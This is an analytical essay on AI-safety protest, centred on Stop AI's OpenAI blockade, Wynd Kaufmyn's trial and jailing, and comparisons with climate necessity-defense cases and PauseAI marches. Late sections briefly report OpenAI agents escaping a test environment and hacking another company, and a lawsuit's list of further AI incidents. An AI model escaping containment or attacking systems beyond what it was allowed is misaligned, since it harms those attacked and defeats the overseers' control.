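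Her protest directly removed four chickens from whatever was happening at the plant, without her needing to persuade a legislature or stop an industry. The jury still convicted her, even though her act wasn't open to the objection that it was merely symbolic. Jurors in a farming county may have disagreed that the chickens needed rescuing, or thought that an inspector should have dealt with the matter.

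### What jurors heard and what they decided

The table compares the cases. "Unclear" means news reports don't settle the point. Nobody seems to have counted the articles about each trial, so the last column is a rough judgment based on the kinds of outlets that covered it.

| Trial | Could jurors consider necessity? | Did they hear experts on the cause? | Result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
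| Delta 5, 2016 | No, withdrawn after the evidence | Yes | Convicted of trespass, acquitted of obstructing a train | Mostly regional |
| Ward, first trial, 2017 | No | No | No verdict | Some national |
| Ward, second trial, 2017 | No | No | Convicted of burglary, no verdict on sabotage | Some national |
| Foster, 2017 | No | No | Convicted | Some national |
| Minnesota valve turners, 2018 | Allowed, but the trial ended first | No | Acquitted by the judge | National |
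| Portland, 2020 | Yes | Unclear | No verdict | Mostly regional |
| Rosenberg, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Convicted | National |
| Golden Gate Bridge, 2026 | No, but they heard about it | Unclear | Convicted of misdemeanors, no verdict on two charges | National, with heavy local coverage |

Hearing protesters' reasons may make jurors more reluctant to convict. None of the juries fully acquitted anyone, but the Portland jury leaned toward acquittal, and the Delta 5 jury acquitted on one of two charges. However, Ward's first jury also failed to convict, without hearing any experts, and the Golden Gate jury heard days of testimony and still returned 43 guilty verdicts. The charges also differed, so these eight trials can't show whether hearing the reasons makes a difference.

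News coverage had little to do with whether experts testified. The Minnesota trial made national news even though it ended before the defense had called a witness, and the Delta 5 trial got less attention even though it had a full set of experts. Reporters probably responded more to the size of the disruption, the length of the possible sentence and the novelty of the ruling. A movement can easily control only the size of the disruption, and more disruption also means heavier charges.

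### Why a friendly ruling may not provide a platform

Even when defendants win the right to argue necessity, a jury may never consider their full defense. The judge can still limit the witnesses, as in Minnesota, or withdraw the defense at the end of the trial, as with the Delta 5. A prosecutor can reduce the charges so that there is no jury, as in Massachusetts. The case can also collapse, leaving the defendants free but without the chance to make their argument in court.

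The process is also slow. The Minnesota defendants waited two years for a two-day trial, and Ward won his appeal two and a half years after he closed the valve.

Even when defendants get to speak, prosecutors can use the trial to make their case too. In San Francisco, they called drivers who had missed work and gone hours without water or a bathroom. Regina Schneider, who missed an oncology appointment, later told the New York Times that people shouldn't harm thousands of others to make a point (Barmann, 2026, *Jury Reportedly Deadlocked In Golden Gate Bridge Protester Trial*). The Times treated the trial largely as a sign of San Francisco's move toward the political center, so its coverage was more about the city's prosecutors and voters than about Gaza. Protesters who blocked an office door would face fewer witnesses like Schneider, but they would probably also get less coverage.

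### Settled science and a present harm

Climate defendants often lost, but they had the advantage of well-established science. The scientists they wanted to call would have described warming that had already been measured and whose cause nearly all their colleagues agreed on. Ward offered evidence that climate change was already harming Washington State, where his jurors lived. He could also connect his act to that harm, because burning less oil lowers emissions, even if only minutely. The main dispute left for a jury was whether breaking the law was a reasonable response.

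An AI protester first has to convince jurors that the danger is real, and no witness can say how much an hour's blockade reduces it. Jurors who heard distinguished experts on both sides might reasonably conclude that the danger was a matter of academic dispute, not an emergency.

Caffese's treatment of the word "genocide" is probably the most realistic model for such a case. A judge could let a protester tell the jury that she believes superintelligence will kill everyone, while instructing jurors that her belief is not an established fact. But a defendant can describe her own beliefs without experts, so a judge who admits testimony about extinction only to show the defendant's state of mind has a good reason to exclude computer scientists as witnesses.

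## The trial and jailing of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI promised that its first trial would be the first in history where a jury was asked about human extinction from AI, and it wanted Sam Altman to testify. So far, Wynd Kaufmyn is the only AI protester to have stood trial before a jury. A judge quashed the subpoena for Altman, and the jury convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026. It is hard to find out how much the jurors heard about extinction.

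Kaufmyn taught at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years and had been protesting for decades. Her earlier causes included nuclear weapons and American policy in Central America, according to *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet. The defendants in *Weber* and *Schoon* had protested about the same two subjects, and the appeal rulings against them now make a necessity defense so difficult.

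### A subpoena on stage

KQED reported that Guido Reichstadter declared Stop AI had "the right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action" before he put a chain through OpenAI's door handles on 22 February 2025. The group therefore had its defense ready before the police arrived. OpenAI called 911 even though its offices were closed that Saturday, and prosecutors later charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanors.

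Criminal defendants, unlike ordinary protesters, can summon witnesses. In November 2025 Altman was on stage at a San Francisco theater with the basketball coach Steve Kerr when a member of the defense team served him with a subpoena. Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* reported that he was "now required to appear as a witness" and quoted a statement in which Stop AI accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on Earth".

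Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash (cancel) his subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the trial judge, and Gazetteer SF reported that the subpoena was quashed in December. Kaufmyn said her lawyers hoped to reissue it, and that calling Altman would be "more than appropriate" if the trial judge allowed the necessity defense. There is no sign that he testified in her case.

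Altman's testimony would probably have helped the protesters more as publicity than as evidence. He could have confirmed his "lights out for all of us" remark, which might have helped show that a reasonable person could fear extinction. But the remark doesn't show that there was an emergency that Saturday, or that the protesters had no legal alternative. Altman could also have told the jury about OpenAI's work on safety.

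### From three defendants to one

The Stop AI event page for the trial that Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner had expected in January 2025 records five attendees. Stop AI announced a "first-of-a-kind trial in history" with three defendants for 21 November 2025, and 18 people attended the press conference, this time with reporters present. Levy (2025) covered the day for the radio station KALW in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, but despite the headline, the trial did not begin that day. It opened in 2026, after repeated postponements, with Kaufmyn as the only defendant.

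Kirchner had failed to appear at the November hearing, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. He has since disappeared, so prosecutors presumably can't try him until somebody finds him. Remmelt Ellen had named Kirchner among those who would testify in an October 2024 post, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, so the group had lost a planned witness as well as a defendant.

Reichstadter, who put the chain on the door, was in jail in early December but free by the day Kaufmyn's trial opened, when he spoke outside City Hall. Neither Gazetteer SF's reports nor the district attorney's announcement of the verdict explains what happened to the charges against him. If prosecutors dropped the charges, he never got the trial he wanted, but they may instead have delayed the case or agreed to a plea deal.

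### What the jurors heard

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue a necessity defense. Neither the district attorney's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report on the sentence states whether Judge Michael Begert let the jury consider that defense.

The best clue that the jury was allowed to consider necessity is that Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the best-known researchers to warn about advanced AI. His expertise would not help the jury decide whether someone had chained a door, so Begert must have thought that the dangers of AI were relevant to the case. ynet also wrote that the jury was not persuaded that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law. Taken literally, this means that the jurors considered necessity and rejected it. But ynet was drawing on American and British reports,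 and a journalist could write the same sentence about almost any protester whom a jury convicts.

Begert could have admitted Russell's testimony for a narrower purpose. One of the charges, trespass with intent to interfere with a business, depends on what Kaufmyn meant to do, and Russell might have helped show that her fear was sincere. Begert could also have heard the evidence and then withdrawn the defense, as the judge did in the trial of the Delta 5.

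If jurors were free to acquit on grounds of necessity and still convicted, the strategy got Stop AI the hearing it wanted, but the group failed to persuade them. If Begert told them to ignore necessity, the verdict is very weak evidence of what they thought about AI.

It is also unclear what Russell told them. He had recently testified in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, where the judge had ruled out discussion of extinction scenarios, NTD reported. He told that jury the first company to develop artificial general intelligence "would have a very big advantage", according to ABC News. The nine Bay Area jurors in that case had heard Russell on the race to build AGI before Kaufmyn's jury reached its verdict, but not on extinction, the issue that mattered most to Stop AI.

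KPFA's *Lisa Dettmer talks to Stop AI members*, a page for a July radio show with Kaufmyn as a guest, described her case as the first in which a court heard "some of the copious evidence" that AI companies are gambling with people's lives. The description is sympathetic, and "some" suggests that the defense did not get all of its evidence admitted. Stop AI may well have kept its promise in a limited form. It is unknown whether anyone asked the jurors to decide about extinction, or how long they deliberated.

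### Four convictions and seven days in jail

On 9 June 2026, the San Francisco District Attorney announced that a jury had convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. Nobody had rioted, but the last offense also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after the police tell them to leave. Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, had sat in front of a door. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) repeated the word "riot" the next day, and its readers could easily have pictured a wilder protest.

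Mishaan told Gazetteer SF that, after the four convictions, Begert had dismissed one of the charges, interfering with a business, "because of first amendment issues". Begert may have relied on that law's exemption for activity that the state or federal constitution protects. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) lists only the other three charges.

Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail. Each day she served counted as two, so she would spend seven days there, starting on 14 August. He also ordered her to stay away from OpenAI's headquarters and imposed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. When the trial opened, she faced up to a year in jail and guessed she would get about 30 days, the term that the Golden Gate Bridge protesters received later that summer.

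Gazetteer SF's report on Kaufmyn's sentence mentions no appeal, but the bridge protesters' lawyers announced one on the day of the verdict in their case, according to Mission Local (2026). California normally allows 30 days to appeal a misdemeanor conviction, so Kaufmyn has probably lost the chance unless her lawyer filed by late July.

An appeal was also Stop AI's only route to a binding precedent. Like Wayne Hsiung, Kaufmyn might have challenged her conviction for trespass with intent, depending on what evidence of her beliefs Begert excluded. Russell's appearance suggests Begert admitted at least some, which would weaken her argument.

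### Disagreement about the verdict

Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the verdict sent "a resounding message rejecting the notion that protesters can endanger public safety". Her announcement does not explain what Stop AI was protesting, and the events it describes don't sound very dangerous. A chained door could trap people in a fire, but the announcement does not mention anyone inside. Michael Foley, who prosecuted the case, was more modest, saying the jury had "stayed focused on the facts of the case and the governing law".

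Kaufmyn said the verdict surprised her, given Russell's testimony. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she told the crowd after her sentencing. She seems to have taken the verdict as a judgment on the danger of AI, but a juror could have believed everything Russell said and still voted to convict, since the office was closed, the police had offered her a place to protest a few feet away, and chaining the door did not make AI noticeably safer.

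If Foley described the jury correctly, both Jenkins and Kaufmyn read too much into the verdict. The jurors decided that Kaufmyn had broken four laws, which she hardly disputed. They could have reached that verdict without any view on whether AI will kill everyone, or on protest in general.

Some of her supporters focused on the punishment. In *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, a statement for the human rights group HRRC, Khan (2026) condemned her imprisonment and urged the authorities not to punish activists disproportionately. A week in jail is unpleasant at 69, but it is near the bottom of the range Begert could have chosen and very short compared with sentences in recent British cases. The criticism that the punishment was disproportionate applies better to the stay-away order.

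Others called Kaufmyn the "Rosa Parks of AI", a phrase IBTimes UK used in the headline of *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* (2026). Parks's trial in Montgomery, Alabama, in December 1955 lasted about half an hour and ended in a fine of $10 plus court costs. It mattered because local organizers used her arrest to start a bus boycott, which tens of thousands of Black residents kept up for more than a year. A separate civil lawsuit, in which Parks was not a plaintiff, then ended segregation on the city's buses. Parks broke the segregation rules she objected to, while Kaufmyn broke trespass laws that she presumably supports in most other cases. The bigger difference is that Stop AI had about 20 people at the courthouse stage and nothing like the boycott for them to join.

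### News coverage from blockade to jail

No one seems to have measured how many people saw news of each stage, so the table gives a rough comparison based on which outlets covered each one.

| Stage | Coverage | What the public could learn about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade, February 2025 | Mostly local | Short quotations from the protesters |
| Subpoena, November 2025 | National | Stop AI's statement, in a story about Altman |
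| Press conference on the day the trial opened, 2026 | Gazetteer SF | Altman's "lights out" remark and a short speech |
| Verdict, June 2026 | Local | Nothing in the district attorney's announcement |
| Sentence, June 2026 | Local | The group's belief, in one sentence, and Russell's name |
| Jail, August 2026 | National and foreign | Kaufmyn's warning and a long interview with another campaigner |

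Stop AI meant the trial to be its platform, but the trial attracted much less attention than the subpoena or the jailing. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at the press conference. About 20 members of the group, most of them dressed in red, heard the AI researcher David Krueger say that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". Kaufmyn thought many people were probably watching the livestream. She also blamed the court, which had told her only the previous Thursday to appear.

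The short notice is a fair excuse, but a movement that depends on trials will often have this problem, because courts change dates at their own convenience. Reporters had already turned up in November for a trial that did not start. That same day, OpenAI locked down its offices because of threats that the authorities believed came from Kirchner, and the lockdown was a bigger story than a postponed hearing.

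The subpoena got far more attention because it involved a famous executive, a live audience and a surprise. Unlike most publicity, it also depended on the arrests, because only someone with a court case can try to make Altman answer questions under oath. But readers saw only one or two sentences of the extinction argument, and a stranger is more likely to laugh at the claim that OpenAI was attempting to murder every living thing than to be persuaded by it. Fewer people probably heard that the subpoena had been quashed.

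Kaufmyn's jailing attracted the widest range of outlets. The San Francisco Standard feature *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI* (Shugerman, 2026) reported that on the eve of her surrender, which was also her 69th birthday, Kaufmyn altered an old pair of jeans while chatting with reporters about going to jail. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026), its second article in two days, reported that she was willing to go to jail to "sound the alarm". Articles also appeared in Israel and Jordan. Nearly all of the headlines were about her age or about her being the first person jailed for protesting AI. The next protester to spend a week in jail will probably get less coverage because they won't be the first, which is a serious problem for a strategy that relies on repetition.

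Reporters may also have been more interested in Kaufmyn when she was jailed in August 2026 than at the verdict, partly because the danger she was talking about had become news. In July, between the verdict and the jailing, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. Khan noted in a statement that Senator Bernie Sanders had recently urged AI companies to pause development, and that more than 13,000 researchers and technology workers had called for international coordination to slow it.

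### An interview from jail

Democracy Now!, a left-wing news program, broadcast the most detailed account of the extinction argument to come out of the case. It recorded Kaufmyn in the county jail, where she said that companies were racing to build AI that would take control and "may kill all of us". She blamed AI for fueling genocide in Gaza, surveillance and fascism, and for causing job losses, suicides and mass shootings. She said that AI executives did not care about other people because they expected to be "uploaded and made immortal". Her complaints about surveillance and jobs are easier to relate to than extinction, but they competed with it for attention. The written introduction to the segment quotes her on surveillance, jobs and suicides but omits her warning that AI may kill everyone.

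The program then turned to Connor Leahy, the US executive director of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers about superintelligence. Leahy had time to explain the argument step by step. He said that AI developers grow their systems from data instead of writing them line by line, so they don't understand how the systems work inside. Training that rewards a system for reaching a goal can make it ruthless in pursuing that goal. Once AI can do the work of the best AI engineers, each generation could build a better one, and people might soon be unable to compete with the result. He wanted governments to make creating superintelligence a crime.

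This resembles the way a radical flank is supposed to help moderates. Kaufmyn's week in jail gave the program a reason to cover the subject, and Leahy, a campaigner who works through legislators, made the case. But Leahy did not need her to be heard. The host mentioned that he had already spoken to the Washington Post and testified to Congress. The program's audience was also probably sympathetic to civil disobedience, so the interview is weak evidence that her jailing reached people who would otherwise have dismissed the issue.

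The subpoena probably brought the extinction claim to its widest audience, and the jailing led to the fullest explanation of it. Neither required a jury to hear any evidence. Stop AI could have got much the same headlines in August even if Russell had never testified.

### Costs and returns

The verdict came more than 15 months after the blockade, and Kaufmyn went to jail two months later. The cost of the defense is not public, but it involved at least a lawyer, a contested subpoena, several hearings and an expert witness, for a blockade that lasted about an hour in front of a closed office. Kaufmyn also had to spend a week in jail and may have to do 128 hours of community service, more than three full-time working weeks. The state's costs were modest. Jenkins credited one prosecutor, one investigator and two paralegals with the case.

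The case brought Stop AI news coverage in several countries, which a small group with few full-time members could hardly have bought. Any effect on the group's size is harder to find. Eighteen people attended the press conference in November 2025, about 20 came when the trial opened, and about 20 came to the sentencing. These figures count who was free that day, not members, but they show no sign of the rapid growth that Stop AI's plan requires. They also predate the jailing, and there are no good figures for recruitment afterward. KPFA mentioned in July that five members had recently taken part in nonviolent direct action in San Francisco, so the conviction had not deterred everyone.

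Kaufmyn might have saved a lot of time by pleading guilty, but she might also have lost the most newsworthy part of the case. Prosecutors often settle minor protest charges without jail, as they did for most of the people arrested on the Golden Gate Bridge. Her trial may have been useful mainly because it led to a jail sentence. A slightly more lenient judge could have only fined her, and the case might then have received very little attention.

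### A lawsuit without an arrest

In November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits prepared a civil case for the court that had tried Kaufmyn. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of breaking California's law on unfair business practices. It begins with the July escape of OpenAI's agents and lists other incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

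Nobody had to be arrested to bring this case. If it proceeds despite the companies' objections, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, whereas Kaufmyn's lawyers could not make Altman testify. A judge could also order the companies to change how they operate, which Stop AI could not have won even with an acquittal.

The lawsuit is only a partial substitute for the trial Stop AI wanted. Judges in California decide unfair competition claims without a jury, and the complaint opens with incidents that have already happened, which are much easier to prove than a risk of extinction. The lawsuit may also make the next blockade harder to defend, because protesters who plead necessity have to show they had no legal alternative, and a prosecutor can cite the lawsuit as one.

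## Other AI protests and public opinion on extinction risk

Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail eighteen months after the blockade that led to her conviction. Other AI protesters have sought attention legally, and have usually received it much sooner. Comparing the two approaches gives some idea of what an arrest adds to a protest.

### Thirty days without food

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, who had just left Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He used a chalkboard sign to call on the company to stop the race to general intelligence. Days later, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a fast outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi stopped after a week. Morgan reports that Reichstadter continued for 30 days, taking only vitamins and electrolytes.

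In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Trazzi said that Gandhi's fasts had inspired him and that a brief PauseAI protest had left him frustrated. He thought protesters put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". Stop AI planned repeated blockades, which required the same persistence, but the group never managed it. A protester who sits lawfully on a sidewalk can return every morning because a judge has no reason to order him away.

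Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the hunger strikes, which required no lawyer, subpoena or trial. A month without food is also at least as good evidence of sincerity as a week in jail. But neither company responded. A hunger strike puts pressure on its target only if the target cares about the striker or expects the public to blame it for the striker's suffering. Gandhi thought a fast should be directed at people who loved the person fasting. Anthropic may have been a better target than most companies, since many of its employees share Reichstadter's fears, but he was asking it to give up its main business while its competitors carried on.

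### Marches within the law

On 28 February 2026, protesters marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300 and called the march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that PauseAI's global chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd "We do not agree on everything" but said they had all concluded that AI should slow down.

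One of the other organizers was Pull the Plug, a new British group whose launch Roger Hallam had announced online that month. It describes itself as a nonviolent grassroots movement. It mainly opposes harm that AI is already doing, such as misinformation, surveillance and damage to the environment, and it wants more democratic control over the technology. After its next march, on 5 December, it planned a public meeting to discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI. The group has taken up Hallam's long-standing interest in citizens' assemblies but has so far not adopted his tactic of mass arrests.

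*Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) reports that hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July. On 20 October, Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded that August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions, organized "Freeze AI Now" rallies in 50 American cities and college campuses. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside an OpenAI office in San Francisco, some with signs about water and data centers. If the other rallies were about as big, roughly 1,200 people took part nationwide. That turnout is small, but few new groups can organize rallies in 50 places at once.

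The table lists the 2026 protests with the clearest figures, including two with arrests. A dash means that the organizers planned a lawful protest.

| Protest | Turnout | Arrests | Main complaint or demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | More than 300 | – | Companies should support a pause |
| San Francisco, 11 July | Hundreds | – | The race to build powerful AI |
| Washington, 10 August | More than 30 | 13 | Political influence, jobs and water |
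| San Francisco, 20 October | About two dozen | – | A freeze on AI development |
| San Francisco, 19 November | More than 100 | About 4 | AI that improves itself |
| PauseAI rally, 21 November | About 1,000 | – | A moratorium on advanced AI |
| London, 5 December | Hundreds | None by mid-afternoon | Big Tech and data centers |

*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the figures for the last two. PauseAI called its November rally its largest to date. The rally was about advanced AI and drew more people than the protests with arrests, which is weak evidence that a protest doesn't need a broad list of complaints to draw a crowd.

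The forum post *One year of PauseAI UK* imagines the group's protests doubling in size every seven months until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a global pause. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, that would take until late 2032. A reader pointed out that some forecasters expect AI to outdo the best human experts by about February 2029, when a march growing at that rate would have only about 10,600 people. The November rally was slightly ahead of schedule. Even so, PauseAI, like Stop AI, expects disaster within a few years, which leaves it very little time to grow.

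### Arrests for other complaints

On 10 August 2026, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. The climate group Sunrise Movement and an anti-AI group called QuitGPT organized the protest. The students held a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and signs accusing the company of buying their senators. After two hours, police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. One of the students, Raya Gupta, said her generation had no guarantee of "jobs after college", clean drinking water or political power.

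These students used much the same method as Stop AI, but their complaint was not about extinction. Police arrested more of them in one afternoon than they did Stop AI members at the February 2025 blockade. On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, police in New York arrested at least four people who tried to block the door of the Nasdaq building in Times Square. Those protesters were mainly worried that ordinary people's pension funds would lose money when the AI bubble burst. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) also describes their anger at military uses of AI. Arrest has spread as a tactic in AI protest, partly to people whose grievances are more familiar than extinction risk.

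The same day, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Many of them did fear extinction, and some wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI would design its own successors. Police arrested four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors. An officer said each would get a ticket and a court date and then be released (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). The order that had sent Reichstadter to jail the previous December covered OpenAI's premises, so protesters may be able to delay the effect of such orders by moving to another company.

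If prosecutors bring charges, these arrests could lead to another jury trial about AI. The defendants could cite new evidence from Anthropic, which warned in its stock offering documents that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A jury might find it hard to call the defendants' fear unreasonable when the company has told investors about the same risk. The warning doesn't help with the other parts of a necessity defense, though, since a long-term risk disclosed to shareholders is not obviously an emergency.

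The arrests do not seem to have added much publicity. KQED covered the lawful October rally of two dozen people as well as the November protest. The arrests gave the second article its headline, *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), but reporters had an obvious reason to be there anyway, because the IPO was the largest stock offering in history. An arrest probably adds more publicity when nothing else about a protest is newsworthy.

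### Whether to break the law

PauseAI's code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman that when Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner wanted to do otherwise, she "kicked them out". She wants "democratic change through democratic means". Her group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message so that people don't associate it with extreme views.

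The rule also fits PauseAI's strategy. In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI proposes an international treaty and asks volunteers to lobby politicians by writing to them, meeting them and staying in touch. Politicians can more comfortably meet volunteers who have not recently chained a door shut in protest. PauseAI also claims that even small protests can get very good coverage because the subject is new. If that is right, protesters who seek arrest are making a large sacrifice for coverage they could get more easily. Felix de Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, adds that the movement must avoid the kind of partisan division that developed over climate change in the United States.

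The group Stop AI replies that lawful pressure is too weak. Its website claims that "Non-violent resistance is the only answer". That is much too strong, especially from a group that now mostly holds lawful protests. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, one of the researchers on the Just Stop Oil survey, gives a better argument. She told Transformer that confrontational protest can draw attention to an issue so that "all boats rise". Based on its research, her group credits Insulate Britain with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups won real policy changes, even though Insulate Britain thought it had failed.

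That is a fair point about the value of disruption, but Insulate Britain blocked major motorways for a demand hardly anyone objects to, while Stop AI has blocked a few office doors for a much more contested one. PauseAI has the stronger case on the evidence so far, because it can hold larger protests than Stop AI while keeping its access to politicians. If Stop AI's arrests do help moderate groups, PauseAI can benefit without allowing its own members to break the law.

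### Violence and its effect on coverage

Rogers also warned that violence can tarnish a whole movement. In November 2025, Kirchner asked for Stop AI's funds after an argument at a planning meeting. Matthew Hall, the group's new leader, refused. By Hall's account, Kirchner then hit him several times in the head and told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". According to Transformer, Stop AI said that Hall had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons. Kirchner later apologized, but the group expelled him. When he disappeared, Stop AI warned the police and the AI companies.

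OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November. Staff received pictures of the suspect and were told to remove their badges when leaving and to avoid clothes with the company's logo, although a senior security official saw "no indication of active threat activity". The news report copied in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* also mentioned demonstrations by PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI condemned Kirchner and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

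On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house. An hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, and PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum, he had asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told "yes", and stopped posting.

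Journalists then covered the groups as possible sources of danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent*, tied the attack to a wider public backlash, and Goldman's article introduced "the anti-AI groups facing questions". When Elmore landed in Washington for a lawful demonstration on Capitol Hill, reporters were asking her about the firebombing. PauseAI's rule against lawbreaking gave her a good answer but didn't prevent the questions.

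Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticizes both groups, argues that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. This is plausible, and a reason for activists to be careful about giving dates and percentages for extinction, but it is a weaker argument against nonviolent protest. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said such protest matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

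The effect on coverage does not seem to have been permanent. By September, headlines about PauseAI were about its surge in support.

### Agreement and salience

Far more people agree with AI protesters than join them, though the share who agree depends on the survey question. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 survey of the British public, 72 percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023. People who worry only about scams, and not about extinction, could also give that answer.

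Poll questions about superintelligence are closer to the protesters' demands. In a 2023 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60 percent of Britons supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to Campaign for AI Safety (2023). In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence and is PauseAI's largest funder, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64 percent thought developers should either wait to build superhuman AI until they can prove it safe and controllable, or never build it. Only 5 percent wanted fast development without regulation.

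The 64 percent includes both people who might support PauseAI's temporary pause and people who might support Stop AI's permanent ban. The wording also makes agreement easy, because few people will tell a pollster that a company should build something before anyone knows it is safe.

Fewer people fear extinction itself. In a 2025 YouGov survey, 43 percent of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the gap between 43 and 64 percent is approximate, but it suggests that many people would hold back superintelligence for other reasons, such as jobs or ordinary caution. Stop AI hoped a trial would convince most of the public that AI will kill everyone. If many people already have other reasons, a campaign for a ban does not need to do that.

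None of these questions measures salience. Pollsters usually measure it by asking people to name the most important issues facing the country, as they did around Extinction Rebellion's protest in April 2019.

PauseAI believes that most people already want AI to slow down but lack urgency. Turnout supports this. Sixty percent of British adults is about 33 million people, and about 300 people marched in London in February 2026. Elmore has offered another explanation, that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

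Salience rose later in the year, at least in Britain. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September. Signing up takes slightly more effort than answering a poll. Two months later, PauseAI's largest rally was still about a tenth the size of Extinction Rebellion's protest in April 2019. The polls above all predate that summer, so they can't show whether agreement rose as well.

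### A risk with no victims yet

Part of the difficulty is that nobody has died in an AI takeover, so protesters have no equivalent of the photographs from Birmingham in 1963. Their lawbreaking also doesn't demonstrate the harm. People who sat at a segregated lunch counter showed onlookers what segregation meant, because the staff refused to serve them. When people sit in front of an AI company's doors, passersby see only a blocked entrance and have to be told what the danger is.

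The December march in London showed the contrast between fear of a local harm and fear of extinction. Thirty-five people came by coach from north Devon to oppose a huge data center planned near Great Torrington, according to *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Royle, 2026). One of them, a farmer and local councillor, feared for the water supply after a severe drought. She could name the site, the company and the harm she expected, and her neighbors could go to a public meeting about it. Someone who fears extinction can also name the companies, but can't say where, when or how it would happen.

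Protesters have to rely on experts to estimate the danger, and the experts disagree. News reports can also differ on a single expert's estimate. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher warned in September 2026 of a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade. Foot's article gave the estimate as 10 percent by the end of the decade, about six years sooner. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot that without a pause even 10 percent was "somewhat optimistic".

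A risk of this size also poses a problem for protesters' credibility. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that it won't happen and their warning will look like a false alarm, even though it was reasonable. If extinction does happen, no one will survive to acknowledge that the warning was right.

Climate campaigners dealt with a similar problem by tying long-term warming to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. AI groups are trying this too, though some people worried about extinction think it is a mistake. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people with a "really bad" understanding of the situation would overwhelm such an alliance, and gave disputes over data centers' water use as an example. The writer Anton Leicht fears that a mass movement would end up promoting misguided policies. Their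 worry is reasonable, because a government could satisfy the Devon protesters by moving a data center to a county with more water without addressing superintelligence.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

AI has now done some of the things protesters warned about. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, which gave protesters a real example of what losing control of AI might look like. On 14 August, demonstrators in hot pink "AI agent" vests walked into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, with balloons and a chorus of "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI", according to *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026).

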